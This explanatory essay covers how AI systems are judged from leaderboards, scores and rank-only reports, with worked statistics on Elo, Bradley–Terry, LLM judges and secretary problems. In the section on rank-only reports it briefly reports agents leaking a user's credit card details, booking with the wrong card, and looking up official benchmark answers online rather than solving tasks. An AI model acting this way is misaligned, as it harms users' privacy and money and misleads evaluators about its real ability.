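# Judging and choosing AI systems from rankings and short summaries of their behaviour

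## What is a rank-only or coarse report, and what does it leave out?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems and reporting the results. The tests range from exam questions with an answer key to long jobs in which a system browses websites or edits software. Some reports are leaderboards, which are public lists that rank AI systems by test scores or by votes between pairs of answers. Others give a single percentage, a pass or fail on a safety test, or a page of description. Companies, government offices and ordinary users often choose a system from such a report without running the system first, so their choice depends heavily on what the report includes and leaves out.

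### Behaviour, and reports of it

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, usually in wording but sometimes in substance too. A system's *behaviour* is therefore a probability distribution, which combines how often each input occurs in use with how likely each output is for that input. For an agent, a system that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, one output is the whole chain of actions. By this definition, the same model behaves differently in a bank and in a school because the inputs differ.

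Nobody can observe a system's whole distribution of outputs, so an evaluator gives it some inputs, collects the outputs, and publishes a summary of that sample, called the *report*. Every report leaves out information. Two systems that behave differently can therefore have identical reports, and a reader who has only the reports cannot tell them apart.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistics behind the most common report, a score on a benchmark (a standard test). For a model *f* and a test of *n* items, the measured error is an average over the items:

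R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for the distance between the model's answer and the correct one. The reader usually wants the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over everything the source of the test questions could produce. R̂ is a sound estimate of R if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that weaker conditions can be enough, though the error bounds may widen. Even a perfect estimate of R describes performance only on questions from that source, so it tells an office little about how the model will handle its letters if they look nothing like the test.

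### Three systems in the same order

In an invented example, a housing office wants an assistant to deal with its tenants and has two tests of 100 tasks each. One is a quiz on the tenancy rules. In the other, the system works on tenants' accounts, looking up payments, updating records and sending out files. Three systems take both tests.

| System | Quiz score | Typical quiz error | Account score | Failures on the account tasks |
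|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 91 | Makes up a rule | 88 | 12, of which 3 sent a tenant's file to a stranger |
| Birch | 90 | Declines to answer | 61 | 39, all handed to a clerk untouched |
| Cedar | 89 | Quotes last year's figures | 23 | 77, mostly left half finished |

Both tests produce the order Ash, Birch, Cedar. A reader can learn from that order which system did better on each test, but very little else. Each system is one question ahead of the next on the quiz, while the gaps on the account tasks are 27 and 38.

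The order doesn't show whether any of the three systems is good enough to use, since it would be the same if Ash had scored 12 and the others less. It also leaves out how they fail. Ash gave private files to strangers three times in a hundred tasks, while Birch never did anything worse than stop. An office with a clerk to spare and a legal duty of confidentiality may well prefer Birch, but it would need more than the order or the scores to reach that preference.

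Real evaluations have the same problem. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, then searched the logs with a language model. They observe that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong card. Successful runs can also differ in ways the score leaves out. On one benchmark, in eight cases, an agent found the official answer on the internet instead of working it out.

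A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). With no ties, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between a system's places on the two lists. For *n* systems, the formula is ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)). Both measures equal 1 for the housing office's two tests. If Ash and Birch had swapped places on the account tasks, tau would have dropped to 1/3 and rho to 1/2, whether their scores differed by one task or sixty. Neither formula includes the size of a gap, so a perfect rank correlation is compatible with everything in the table above.

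### From a verdict to free sampling

Reports differ in how much of the sample they keep, and a pass or fail keeps the least. If the office sets its pass mark on the account tasks at 60, Ash and Birch both pass, and the report doesn't show that their scores differ by 27 tasks.

A *rank-only report* gives the order of several systems but not the size of the gaps between them. It usually gives more information than a verdict such as "passed", but it lacks a verdict's fixed standard. Ranking first therefore doesn't show that a system is good enough, which a pass can do if somebody chose the pass mark sensibly.

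A score shows the gaps between systems that a ranking leaves out, but it depends on the conditions of the test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B. It scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, under one piece of test software and 48.8 under another. Both numbers are valid records, but a reader who sees only one of them, without the name of the software, might mistake the roughly 15-point effect of the set-up for a difference in ability.

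An interval around a score estimates how much chance could have affected it. On a test of 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval for a score around 90 extends about six points either way. The housing office's quiz therefore gives little evidence of a difference between its three systems, while the account tasks show clear differences.

*Item-level results* record the outcome on each question, so a reader can see whether errors are concentrated in one kind of case. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing the questions, test conditions and responses along with the per-item scores. Every benchmark run already generates this material, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. The paper's archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models is meant to show that publication is feasible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*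 (2025) had to work from average scores because many benchmarks have no item-level data available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the analysis, even though the answers would be the same.

A *transcript* is the full record of what an evaluator gave a system and what the system produced. For agents, the important differences often show only there. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both fail a task, one through a minor syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the project. A pass-or-fail benchmark gives both the same score. Likewise, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the fix from the project's history.

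*Free sampling* is evaluation in which the evaluator may give the system any input and read as many outputs as they want. Unlike someone reading a pile of transcripts, the evaluator picks the questions. The housing office could invent two tenants with the same surname and see whose file Ash sends out, a case that may never come up in somebody else's transcripts.

The term *coarse summary* covers any report that compresses much behaviour into little: a rank, a pass or fail, one score, a short description.

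### How much information a report can carry

Information theory gives a rough measure of these differences in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A report chosen from N possible reports carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Report on a 100-question test | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| One system's rank among ten | 3.3 bits |
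| One system's score, 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits |
| The full order of ten systems | 21.8 bits |
| One system's right or wrong on every question | 100 bits |
| A single transcript of 1,000 tokens | roughly 3,700 bits |

Ten systems have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the full order carries 21.8 bits. This is less than ten times the 3.3 bits for one place, because each place already filled leaves fewer for the remaining systems. All of these figures are upper limits, reached only when every outcome is equally likely. If 95 systems in 100 pass some test, the verdict carries only about 0.3 bits on average, since the reader could usually have guessed it.

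The figure for transcripts depends on how much information each token (a word or part of a word) carries. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to measure how predictable each next token was in 925 short stories. They found 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. Agent transcripts are far longer than 1,000 tokens. The runs of Kapoor and colleagues used 2.5 billion tokens in model calls, or about 115,000 per run. At 3.7 bits per token, that is about 425,000 bits per run.

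That figure is surely too high, because an agent's calls repeat earlier text and computer output is not fiction. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) also found, in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, that in many kinds of text, characters keep getting easier to predict as the preceding text grows to about ten thousand characters, so long documents carry less information per word than short ones. A quarter of the figure would still be over 100,000 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a rank.

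But the number of bits in a report measures how much information it can carry, which is a poor guide to how useful it is. Most of the bits in a transcript encode choices of wording that no buyer cares about. A single well-chosen bit, such as whether a system ever sent a file to a stranger, could be more useful to the housing office than a complete ranking of ten systems.

### How leaderboards are made

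Some leaderboards rank models by votes from visitors to a website. On the best known, Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the names, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Votes cast when the visitor already knows the names do not count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. The site feeds the votes into a Bradley–Terry model, which turns records of wins and losses into strength scores, and sorts the models by score. The site does not check answers against an answer key, so the score measures how often people prefer a model's answers to the requests they happened to bring.

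Besides each model's rank, Arena's site lists its score, margin of error, number of votes, price and "rank spread", which gives the best and worst ranks the model could have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above that model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of that model's interval.

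In a top-ten table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, made from votes released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth with a score of 1079 and an interval from 1073 to 1086. By the rule above, it could have belonged anywhere from second to ninth among those ten models. The interval for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not overlap any other model's. Someone who saw only the ranks could not tell that the first place was well supported while the fourth was almost meaningless. Ranks can also depend on the formula used, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes research in which different ranking methods gave different results from the same votes.

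The makers of a test-based leaderboard choose the tasks themselves, run every model on them under the same conditions, grade the outputs and combine the grades. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents one such index in detail. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations into one number. The evaluations fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. By the counts listed there, each model's number summarises about 6,250 attempts at some 5,150 tasks.

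That number depends on choices about how to weight and score each test. An exam of 1,000 difficult academic questions and a set of 66 tasks on a computer's command line each contribute 10% of the index, so one command-line task moves it about fifteen times as much as one exam question. In a test of office automation, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. That penalty is sensible, but a model that achieves none of the task's objectives also gets zero, and the average doesn't show which of the two happened.

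### Who sees only the summary, and why

Buyers, the public and many officials rarely see more than a score. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own uses for a model, and even the technical staff did not know the standard benchmarks. They also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model and overlook others that might do the job equally well and better suit the city's other values.

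Specialists are more suspicious of rankings but don't have much better information. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers and found deep distrust of leaderboard rankings alongside continued use of them as a rough aid. Five had barely known the leaderboards existed, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' advice, which is also a coarse summary and has no published method. The eight were recruited largely through one university department and cannot represent the whole profession.

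Cost is the most obvious reason reports leave things out. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees, and Kapoor and colleagues left one expensive model out of a web benchmark because they expected a bill of about $20,000. Reading the transcripts would be even more expensive than running the agents, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100,000 hours to get through Kapoor and colleagues' 2.5 billion tokens. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises evaluators with large datasets to read a sample of the transcripts, so even people who have the full record usually work from part of it.

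Summaries also make comparison easy, which helps someone who has an afternoon to choose among thirty candidates. Amsterdam's raw scores for factuality and honesty were unreadable, so Samson and colleagues replaced them with coarser five-point ratings. They set these beside columns for bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data, and no model came out best on everything. For most people choosing among that many candidates in so little time, seeing these trade-offs is probably worth the lost precision.

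Other publishers withhold details on purpose. Artificial Analysis runs its office automation test on 657 private tasks. Test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Arena releases prompts and voting outcomes for a portion of its data but withholds full conversation logs, citing privacy and methodological reasons. Evaluators have an even stronger reason to publish only their verdict when the subject is dangerous, because a transcript showing that a system can explain how to make a biological weapon contains the explanation.

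## Can an ordering show how much better one system is than another?

An ordering alone cannot show how much better one system is than another. The housing office's two tests gave the same order with very different gaps. Finding the size of a gap requires more information, such as how often each system wins or a person's choices between gambles.

### What an order leaves open

A function is *strictly increasing* if a larger input always gives a larger output. Multiplying by a thousand is one example, and squaring positive numbers is another. Applying such a function to every system's score can change the gaps between the scores but not their order. Conversely, whenever two lists of scores put the systems in the same order, some strictly increasing function turns one list into the other. For the housing office, such a function turns the quiz scores of 91, 90 and 89 into the account scores of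 88, 61 and 23.

Economists call information about order alone *ordinal*, and information that includes the sizes of the gaps *cardinal*. Repeating a comparison doesn't turn ordinal information into cardinal information if the judge always recognises the better system. That judge will pick Ash over Birch every time, whether Ash's lead is small or large.

The number of places between two systems doesn't show how much better one is than the other. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the third model was 15 points behind the first, while the tenth was six points behind the fifth. A reader who judged by places alone would wrongly conclude that the second gap was larger.

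An ordering doesn't show how much better one system is than another, but some decisions don't need that information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a true set of values R would produce, and h(R) the best decision under R. The data is enough if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies h(R₁) = h(R₂). By this test, an ordering is enough for choosing the top scorer, but not for deciding whether the top scorer is worth twice the price of the runner-up.

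### Getting a gap from a win rate

Votes between pairs of answers contain more than an order, because the better system sometimes loses. The Bradley–Terry model behind LMArena's leaderboards makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between the two systems' strengths, written θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A wins a share p of its votes against B, rearranging the formula gives the gap in strength:

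θ_A − θ_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which rates chess players. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the Elo version, which replaces e with 10 and divides the difference in ratings by 400. The gap is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's probability of winning. If A wins 64 votes in 100, its odds are 64/36, or about 1.78. The logarithm of that is about 0.25, so A is about 100 points ahead.

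| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the stronger system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text list with 1,527 points, seven more than the model in second place. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the second-place model's 51% of the time. Arena would need about 9,500 direct votes between the two models for a 95% interval around that win rate to exclude a tie. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, would be expected to win about 22% of its votes against the leader.

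### Why the votes have to be noisy

We can estimate the size of the gap between two systems only because the votes are partly random. Suppose each answer's appeal to a voter is the strength of the system plus a random amount, and the voter picks the answer that appeals more. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The further system A's strength is above system B's, the less often chance puts B ahead, so the share of votes B wins measures the gap. Without randomness, A would win every vote and the estimated gap would be infinite, even if A were only slightly stronger.

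Bradley–Terry scores therefore measure differences in strength relative to the noise in voters' judgments. If voters took more care and the random part of their judgments halved, a 64% win rate would rise to 76% and the leaderboard gap would grow from 100 points to 200, even though the systems' answers hadn't changed. So a 100-point gap can reflect a larger difference in quality on a site with careless voters than on one with careful voters.

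Draws also affect the size of the gaps between systems. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the group that started the site, explains that its rating model counted a draw as half a win and half a loss, which treats it as evidence that the two systems are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested that idea on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of results were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on requests that an AI grader rated as very easy, but had almost no connection with the difference between the two models' ratings. Four rating systems also predicted results 0.5% to 3% better on average when they ignored draws in updating their scores.

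If most draws come from easy requests, they shrink the rating gaps for a reason that has little to do with the systems. For example, two systems might be 100 points apart when draws are excluded. If 35% of all their results are draws and each counts as half a win, the stronger system's win rate falls from 64% to 59%, and the gap shrinks to 64 points. If visitors asked easier questions, there would be more draws and the gap would shrink further.

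### When the formula is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each system's strength stays fixed. Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline. LMSYS switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model because it had the full record of votes and most language models don't change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that fitting all the games at once settles on the true strength, if one exists, while updating a score after each game never does.

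Companies can change the models they host without notice. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 whose votes it had pooled, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. The gap corresponds to a 57% win rate for the older version, but LMSYS could not be sure that voters preferred it, because the older version was no longer on the site when newer competing models were added, and the site's visitors might also have changed.

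Differences in taste cause a deeper problem, because the model treats them as noise. A 64% win rate could mean that every voter slightly prefers A and sometimes wavers. It could also mean that 64% of voters always prefer A and the other 36% always prefer B. The leaderboard shows a 100-point gap either way. But if tastes are split, A will always suit some buyers and never suit others, and buyers can't tell from the score which group they belong to.

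Majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of three strength scores can reproduce these results. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives all three systems the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists this among Elo's well-known drawbacks, and adds that Elo's predictions can be wrong even when there are no cycles.

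In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in strength between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the model therefore requires A to beat C 76% of the time. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails on some simple games with a clear order because it adds gaps in this way.

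The gaps between scores can be badly wrong even when the order is right. Suppose voters often overlook small differences but rarely miss a large one, so that A beats B in 51% of votes, B beats C in 51%, and A beats C in 99%. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A 131 points ahead of B, which implies that A will win 68% of their votes rather than 51%.

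Real votes don't follow the formula exactly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested it on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 language models. The test was whether extra information about the players improved on predictions from strengths alone. If the formula were true, the extra information could not help, because the difference in strength would already contain everything relevant. It improved the predictions for all eight sets, so none of them followed the formula exactly.

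Elo's formula often predicts well even though it is false. On the Arena votes, its average prediction error was 0.6607, slightly lower than the 0.6611 and 0.6619 of two more flexible methods that can represent circles. (Predicting 50% every time would score 0.693.) The fitted order is also fairly reliable if every pair is equally likely to meet, because it then matches the order of average win rates. If some pairs meet much more often than others, the fitted order can be wrong even when a clear true order exists and the votes are unlimited.

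*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the formula. It trains a machine-learning model to estimate how often voters would prefer each system on each kind of request, then uses the actual votes to correct the model's errors, with more weight on pairs of systems that are rarely compared. The evaluator can turn the corrected win rates into whatever score is most useful, such as the *Borda score*, which is a system's average chance of winning against each of the others.

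In simulations with 1,000 samples, the correction cut the error in Borda scores by more than half. The 95% intervals contained the true values in 94% of runs, compared with 17% without the correction. On about 33,000 Arena prompts, different scores produced somewhat different orders from the same votes, so an evaluator who drops the formula still has to choose which score to use.

Borda scores can also hide the size of a gap. In the example where A barely beats B, the scores would be 0.75 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.25 for C. These are correct averages, but a reader would again think that A was well ahead of B. To see the near-tie, the reader needs A's win rate against B.

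### Getting a gap from choices between gambles

People's choices between gambles can also show how much better they think one outcome is than another, even if they make no errors. Choosing an AI system is itself a gamble, because whoever gives it a task can't be sure what it will do. On the housing office's account tasks, Ash finished 88 in 100 and leaked a file in three others. Suppose the remaining nine went to a clerk without causing any extra trouble. Birch finished 61 and passed the other 39 to the clerk. Everyone at the office agrees that a finished task is best, a task for the clerk is second best and a leak is worst, but this order doesn't settle which system to use.

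In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn choices between gambles into numbers. Give the best outcome, a finished task, a value of 1, and the worst, a leak, a value of 0. Then offer the manager a choice: the clerk does the task for certain, or the office takes a gamble that has a probability p of finishing it and otherwise leaks a file. The value of the clerk is the p at which the manager has no preference. The average values of the two systems are then:

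Ash: 0.88 + 0.09p

Birch: 0.61 + 0.39p

Ash is the better choice if p is below 0.9, and Birch if it is above. A manager who would accept even odds of a leak to avoid using the clerk has p = 0.5, which gives 0.925 for Ash and 0.805 for Birch. One who would accept at most a 1% risk has p = 0.99 and should choose Birch. Both managers rank the three outcomes in the same order.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of some *utility* function u. The person can compare any two gambles, and the preferences never run in a circle. For any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Adding the same third possibility to both sides of a choice, with the same probability, doesn't reverse the preference. The person's choices determine u except for its scale and zero point,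 so u and 2u + 5 describe the same preferences.

Other increasing functions can change the recommendation. If a manager values the clerk at 0.92, squaring the three utilities gives 1, 0.8464 and 0. The order of outcomes stays the same, but the clerk's value falls below 0.9, so the recommendation switches from Birch to Ash.

Experiments have found that people often break this method's conditions, especially the one about adding a third possibility. The utilities also include a person's attitude to risk, and one manager's utilities can't be compared with another's. Vote-based leaderboards don't provide the data this method needs, because their voters choose between two answers and never between gambles.

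### What comparisons can reveal about a reward function

The same mathematics matters when researchers train AI systems on human comparisons. A *reward function* gives a number to each step of a system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards a higher total. Researchers often infer this function by showing people two stretches of behaviour and asking which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out what researchers still couldn't determine about the reward function with unlimited data of this kind.

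| What people compare | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Stretches of behaviour, without errors | At least the scale; in some settings, much of the spacing too |
| Stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry noise of a known level | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Gambles over whole runs | The scale, changes that shift every run's total equally, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |

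Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because how often the worse option wins indicates the size of the gap, as upsets do on a leaderboard. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If the noise level were unknown, the scale of the reward would be unknown too, since doubling both the reward and the noise produces the same choices.

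The undetermined details are often harmless. For example, a system that seeks the highest total reward behaves the same way if every reward doubles. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they give only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to choose well when actions have uncertain results. The housing office has the same difficulty choosing between Ash and Birch.

### The missing anchor

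Neither win rates nor gambles show whether any system on the list is good enough to use. Adding 500 points to every score on a leaderboard wouldn't change any predicted vote, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Utilities have the same limitation, because someone has to choose which outcomes count as 0 and 1. The best system in a bad set can therefore have the same score and lead as the best system in a good set.

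Converting exam results into comparisons likewise discards each system's absolute score. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models, each of which had attempted the questions from four mathematics contests 80 times. The pairwise methods give a model a win when it solves a question its rival doesn't, and record a tie when both solve it or both fail. If A solves every problem that B solves, plus ten more out of 100, the record shows ten wins for A and 90 ties, whether B solved 90 problems or none.

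This treatment largely preserves the order but discards the percentage of problems solved. When the methods used all 80 attempts, their orders had an average Kendall's tau of 0.93 to 0.95 with the order by accuracy, depending on the contest.

An evaluator can restore the missing reference point by including something of known quality in the comparison. In Skalse and colleagues' noisy comparisons, people can compare a step with an empty stretch of behaviour, whose reward is zero by definition, and this fixes the level of the rewards. The housing office could have its own clerk answer some of the requests. If a system won half its votes against the clerk, the voters would consider it about as good as the clerk, however bad the other systems were.

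Votes sometimes already contain a weaker anchor. The Arena data that Frauen and colleagues used distinguishes ordinary ties from ties in which both answers were bad. A leaderboard that counts every tie as half a win discards that distinction.

### When the judge is an AI model

Expert graders are expensive, so evaluators often ask a language model to mark the answers. The model's accuracy may be unknown, and it may favour long answers or its own. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a judge's marks are enough to recover the true order of the systems without expert marks. The paper assumes unlimited data, so any remaining doubt comes from the judge and not from a small sample.

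With only two marks, right and wrong, the order is recoverable under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a system's true share of right answers is π, the judge passes a share q of all its answers:

q = πt + (1 − π)f

Solving for the true share gives π = (q − f) / (t − f). If t is larger than f, and both are the same for every system, then a higher q means a higher π, so the system with more passes is the better one.

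The size of the gap remains unknown because the judge's pass rate is an unknown increasing function of the true share of correct answers, which preserves only the order. Suppose the judge passes 70% of A's answers and 60% of B's. If it passes 80% of correct answers (t = 0.8) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), the true shares are 83% for A and 67% for B. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.55, they are 43% and 14%.

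A judge that is easier on some systems than on others can also get the order wrong. Vossler and colleagues prove that the order can still be recovered if there are at least two judges and four systems, and the judges are inconsistent only when they mark their own answers.

With three or more marks, even a consistent judge may not be enough. In this invented example, the judge gives 100 answers from each of two systems a mark from 1 to 3:

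| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks (ones, twos, threes) | 20, 65, 15 | 35, 40, 25 |
| True average if the judge is always right | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| True average if the judge gives a two to half the answers that deserve a three | 2.10 | 2.15 |

System A is better if the judge is accurate, and system B is better if the judge gives top marks too rarely. More answers from the same judge wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both fit the marks perfectly. There can still be only one plausible order when systems differ by a very large amount, but the order of closely matched systems depends on what the evaluator assumes about the judge.

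Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend stating those assumptions and checking how the ranking changes under different ones. In some of their tests, this made the uncertainty ranges for the ranks considerably more reliable. Measuring the judge's error rates is a more direct remedy. If experts mark a sample of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate t and f, and the formula for π then gives each system's true share of right answers as well as its place in the order.

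## What is lost by choosing on ranks alone?

A buyer needs only a correct ranking to pick the top scorer. If a publisher wants the most accurate of thirty translation systems, would pay the same price for any of them, and can compare them all at once, it loses nothing by not seeing the scores.

Few real choices are this simple. Candidates may arrive one after another, a different judge may have scored each one, or a single system may have to serve people who want different things. In each case, choosing by a correct ranking can give a worse result than choosing by the scores. Mathematicians have worked out how much worse for several such problems, most of which are much older than language models.

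### When candidates arrive one at a time

In the *secretary problem*, an employer interviews *n* applicants in random order for one post. The employer must accept or reject each applicant on the spot and can't call anyone back. After each interview, the employer knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones. The aim is to hire the best of the *n*, and hiring the second best counts as failure.

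The best rule is to reject the first *r* applicants and then accept the first one who beats everybody so far. *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (2026) explains why. An applicant who isn't the best so far can't be the best overall, so the employer should never accept one. If the *i*-th of *n* applicants is the best so far, the chance that no later one is better is *i*/*n*. This chance grows as the interviews go on, so the employer should be choosier early on.

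To find the best *r*, note that the best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so each position *i* has probability 1/n. If *i* is greater than *r*, the employer hires that applicant only if the best of the previous i − 1 was among the *r* rejected at the start. Otherwise the employer would already have hired somebody else. The chance of this is r/(i − 1). Adding up the positions after *r* gives the chance of success:

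P = (r/n) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(n−1))

With ten applicants, the best choice is to reject the first three (r = 3), which succeeds 39.9% of the time. *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds* (Samuels, 1993) shows that if the employer rejects a share *x* of the applicants at the start, the chance of success approaches −x ln x as *n* grows. This is highest at x = 1/e, where both the share rejected and the chance of success are about 0.368.

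Now suppose the employer sees a score for each applicant and knows the distribution the scores come from, so each score can be converted to a percentile between 0 and 1. In *Winning Rate in the Full-Information Best Choice Problem*, Gnedin and Miretskiy describe the optimal rule, which Gilbert and Mosteller found in 1966. The employer accepts the first applicant who is the best so far and whose percentile is above a threshold that falls as fewer applicants remain. With one applicant still to come, the threshold is 0.5, because someone at the 60th percentile has a 60% chance of beating the last applicant. The threshold is 0.69 with two still to come and about 0.92 with nine. As the number of applicants grows, the chance of hiring the best one approaches 0.580.

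The gap between 0.368 and 0.580 arises because an employer with ranks alone has to reject applicants to learn what a good one looks like. An outstanding first applicant looks the same as a poor one, since both rank first out of one. The employer therefore rejects more than a third of the applicants before hiring anyone, and the best applicant is among them 37% of the time. An employer with scores can hire an outstanding first applicant immediately. With 100 applicants, the best one is interviewed first in 1% of searches. By Gnedin and Miretskiy's formula, the score-based rule hires the best applicant at the first interview in about 0.55% of all searches, while the rank-only rule never does.

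Scores can be much less useful to an employer who doesn't know their scale. Samuels reports that if the scores are spread evenly over a range of known width but unknown position, the best guarantee is 0.435. If the width is also unknown, the guarantee drops to 0.368, the same as with ranks alone. But if the scores follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, an employer with many applicants can learn both from the scores as they come in and still approach 0.580.

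The loss also depends on what counts as success. An employer who is content with a good applicant can instead minimise the average rank of the person hired. Samuels gives the lowest possible average using ranks alone as about 3.87, however many applicants there are, so an employer with a thousand applicants can expect to hire roughly the fourth best. With known scores, the lowest possible average is somewhere between 1.85 and 2.33.

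Someone choosing an AI system can usually go back to an older one, which reduces what is lost by choosing on ranks alone. In another version of the problem that Samuels analyses, each candidate stays available for a fixed fraction of the whole period. If that fraction is one half, the best rule using only ranks is to take the first candidate who is still the best so far when their offer expires. This rule finds the overall best about 81% of the time, compared with 58% for an employer who knows all the scores but must decide at once. A buyer choosing among thirty systems that are all still on sale loses nothing from offers expiring.

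### When a different judge scores each candidate

Scores from different reviewers are hard to compare because one reviewer's 6 may be another's 8, so it seems safer to keep only each reviewer's ranking of the candidates. If each reviewer saw only one candidate, there is no ranking to keep, and the scores seem worthless.

The numbers behind the ranks still contain some information, and a simple game that Samuels describes shows why. Two slips of paper have different numbers on them. A player turns one over at random and must guess whether it is the larger. The player picks some number *x* in advance, and guesses that the first slip is the larger if its number is above *x* and the smaller otherwise. If both numbers are on the same side of *x*, the player is right half the time. If *x* falls between them, the player is always right. So the overall chance of being right is above one half whenever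 *x* has any chance of falling between the two.

Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, apply a similar idea to reviewers. Two reviewers each score one of two items, and chance decides who gets which. Each reviewer turns the true value of an item into a score by a private rule. The rule can be anything at all, as long as a better item would always get a higher score from that reviewer. Wang and Shah's method usually picks the item with the higher score, but not always. If the scores are y₁ and y₂, it picks the higher one with probability

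(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2

where *w* is a function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). A bigger gap therefore makes the method more likely to trust the scores.

In Wang and Shah's example, the two items are worth 4 and 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second, more generous reviewer would score them 6 and 8. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1 and 8, and the method picks the better item with probability 0.94. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 6 and 5, in the wrong order, but the gap is only 1, so the method still picks the better item with probability 0.25. The average is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always picking the higher score.

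This works for any pair of reviewers because both would give the better item a higher score. When the more generous reviewer has the better item, the reviewer's generosity and the item's quality both widen the gap between the two scores. When the stricter reviewer has it, the two effects partly cancel. Ranks discard the size of the gap, which is the only evidence of which case has occurred.

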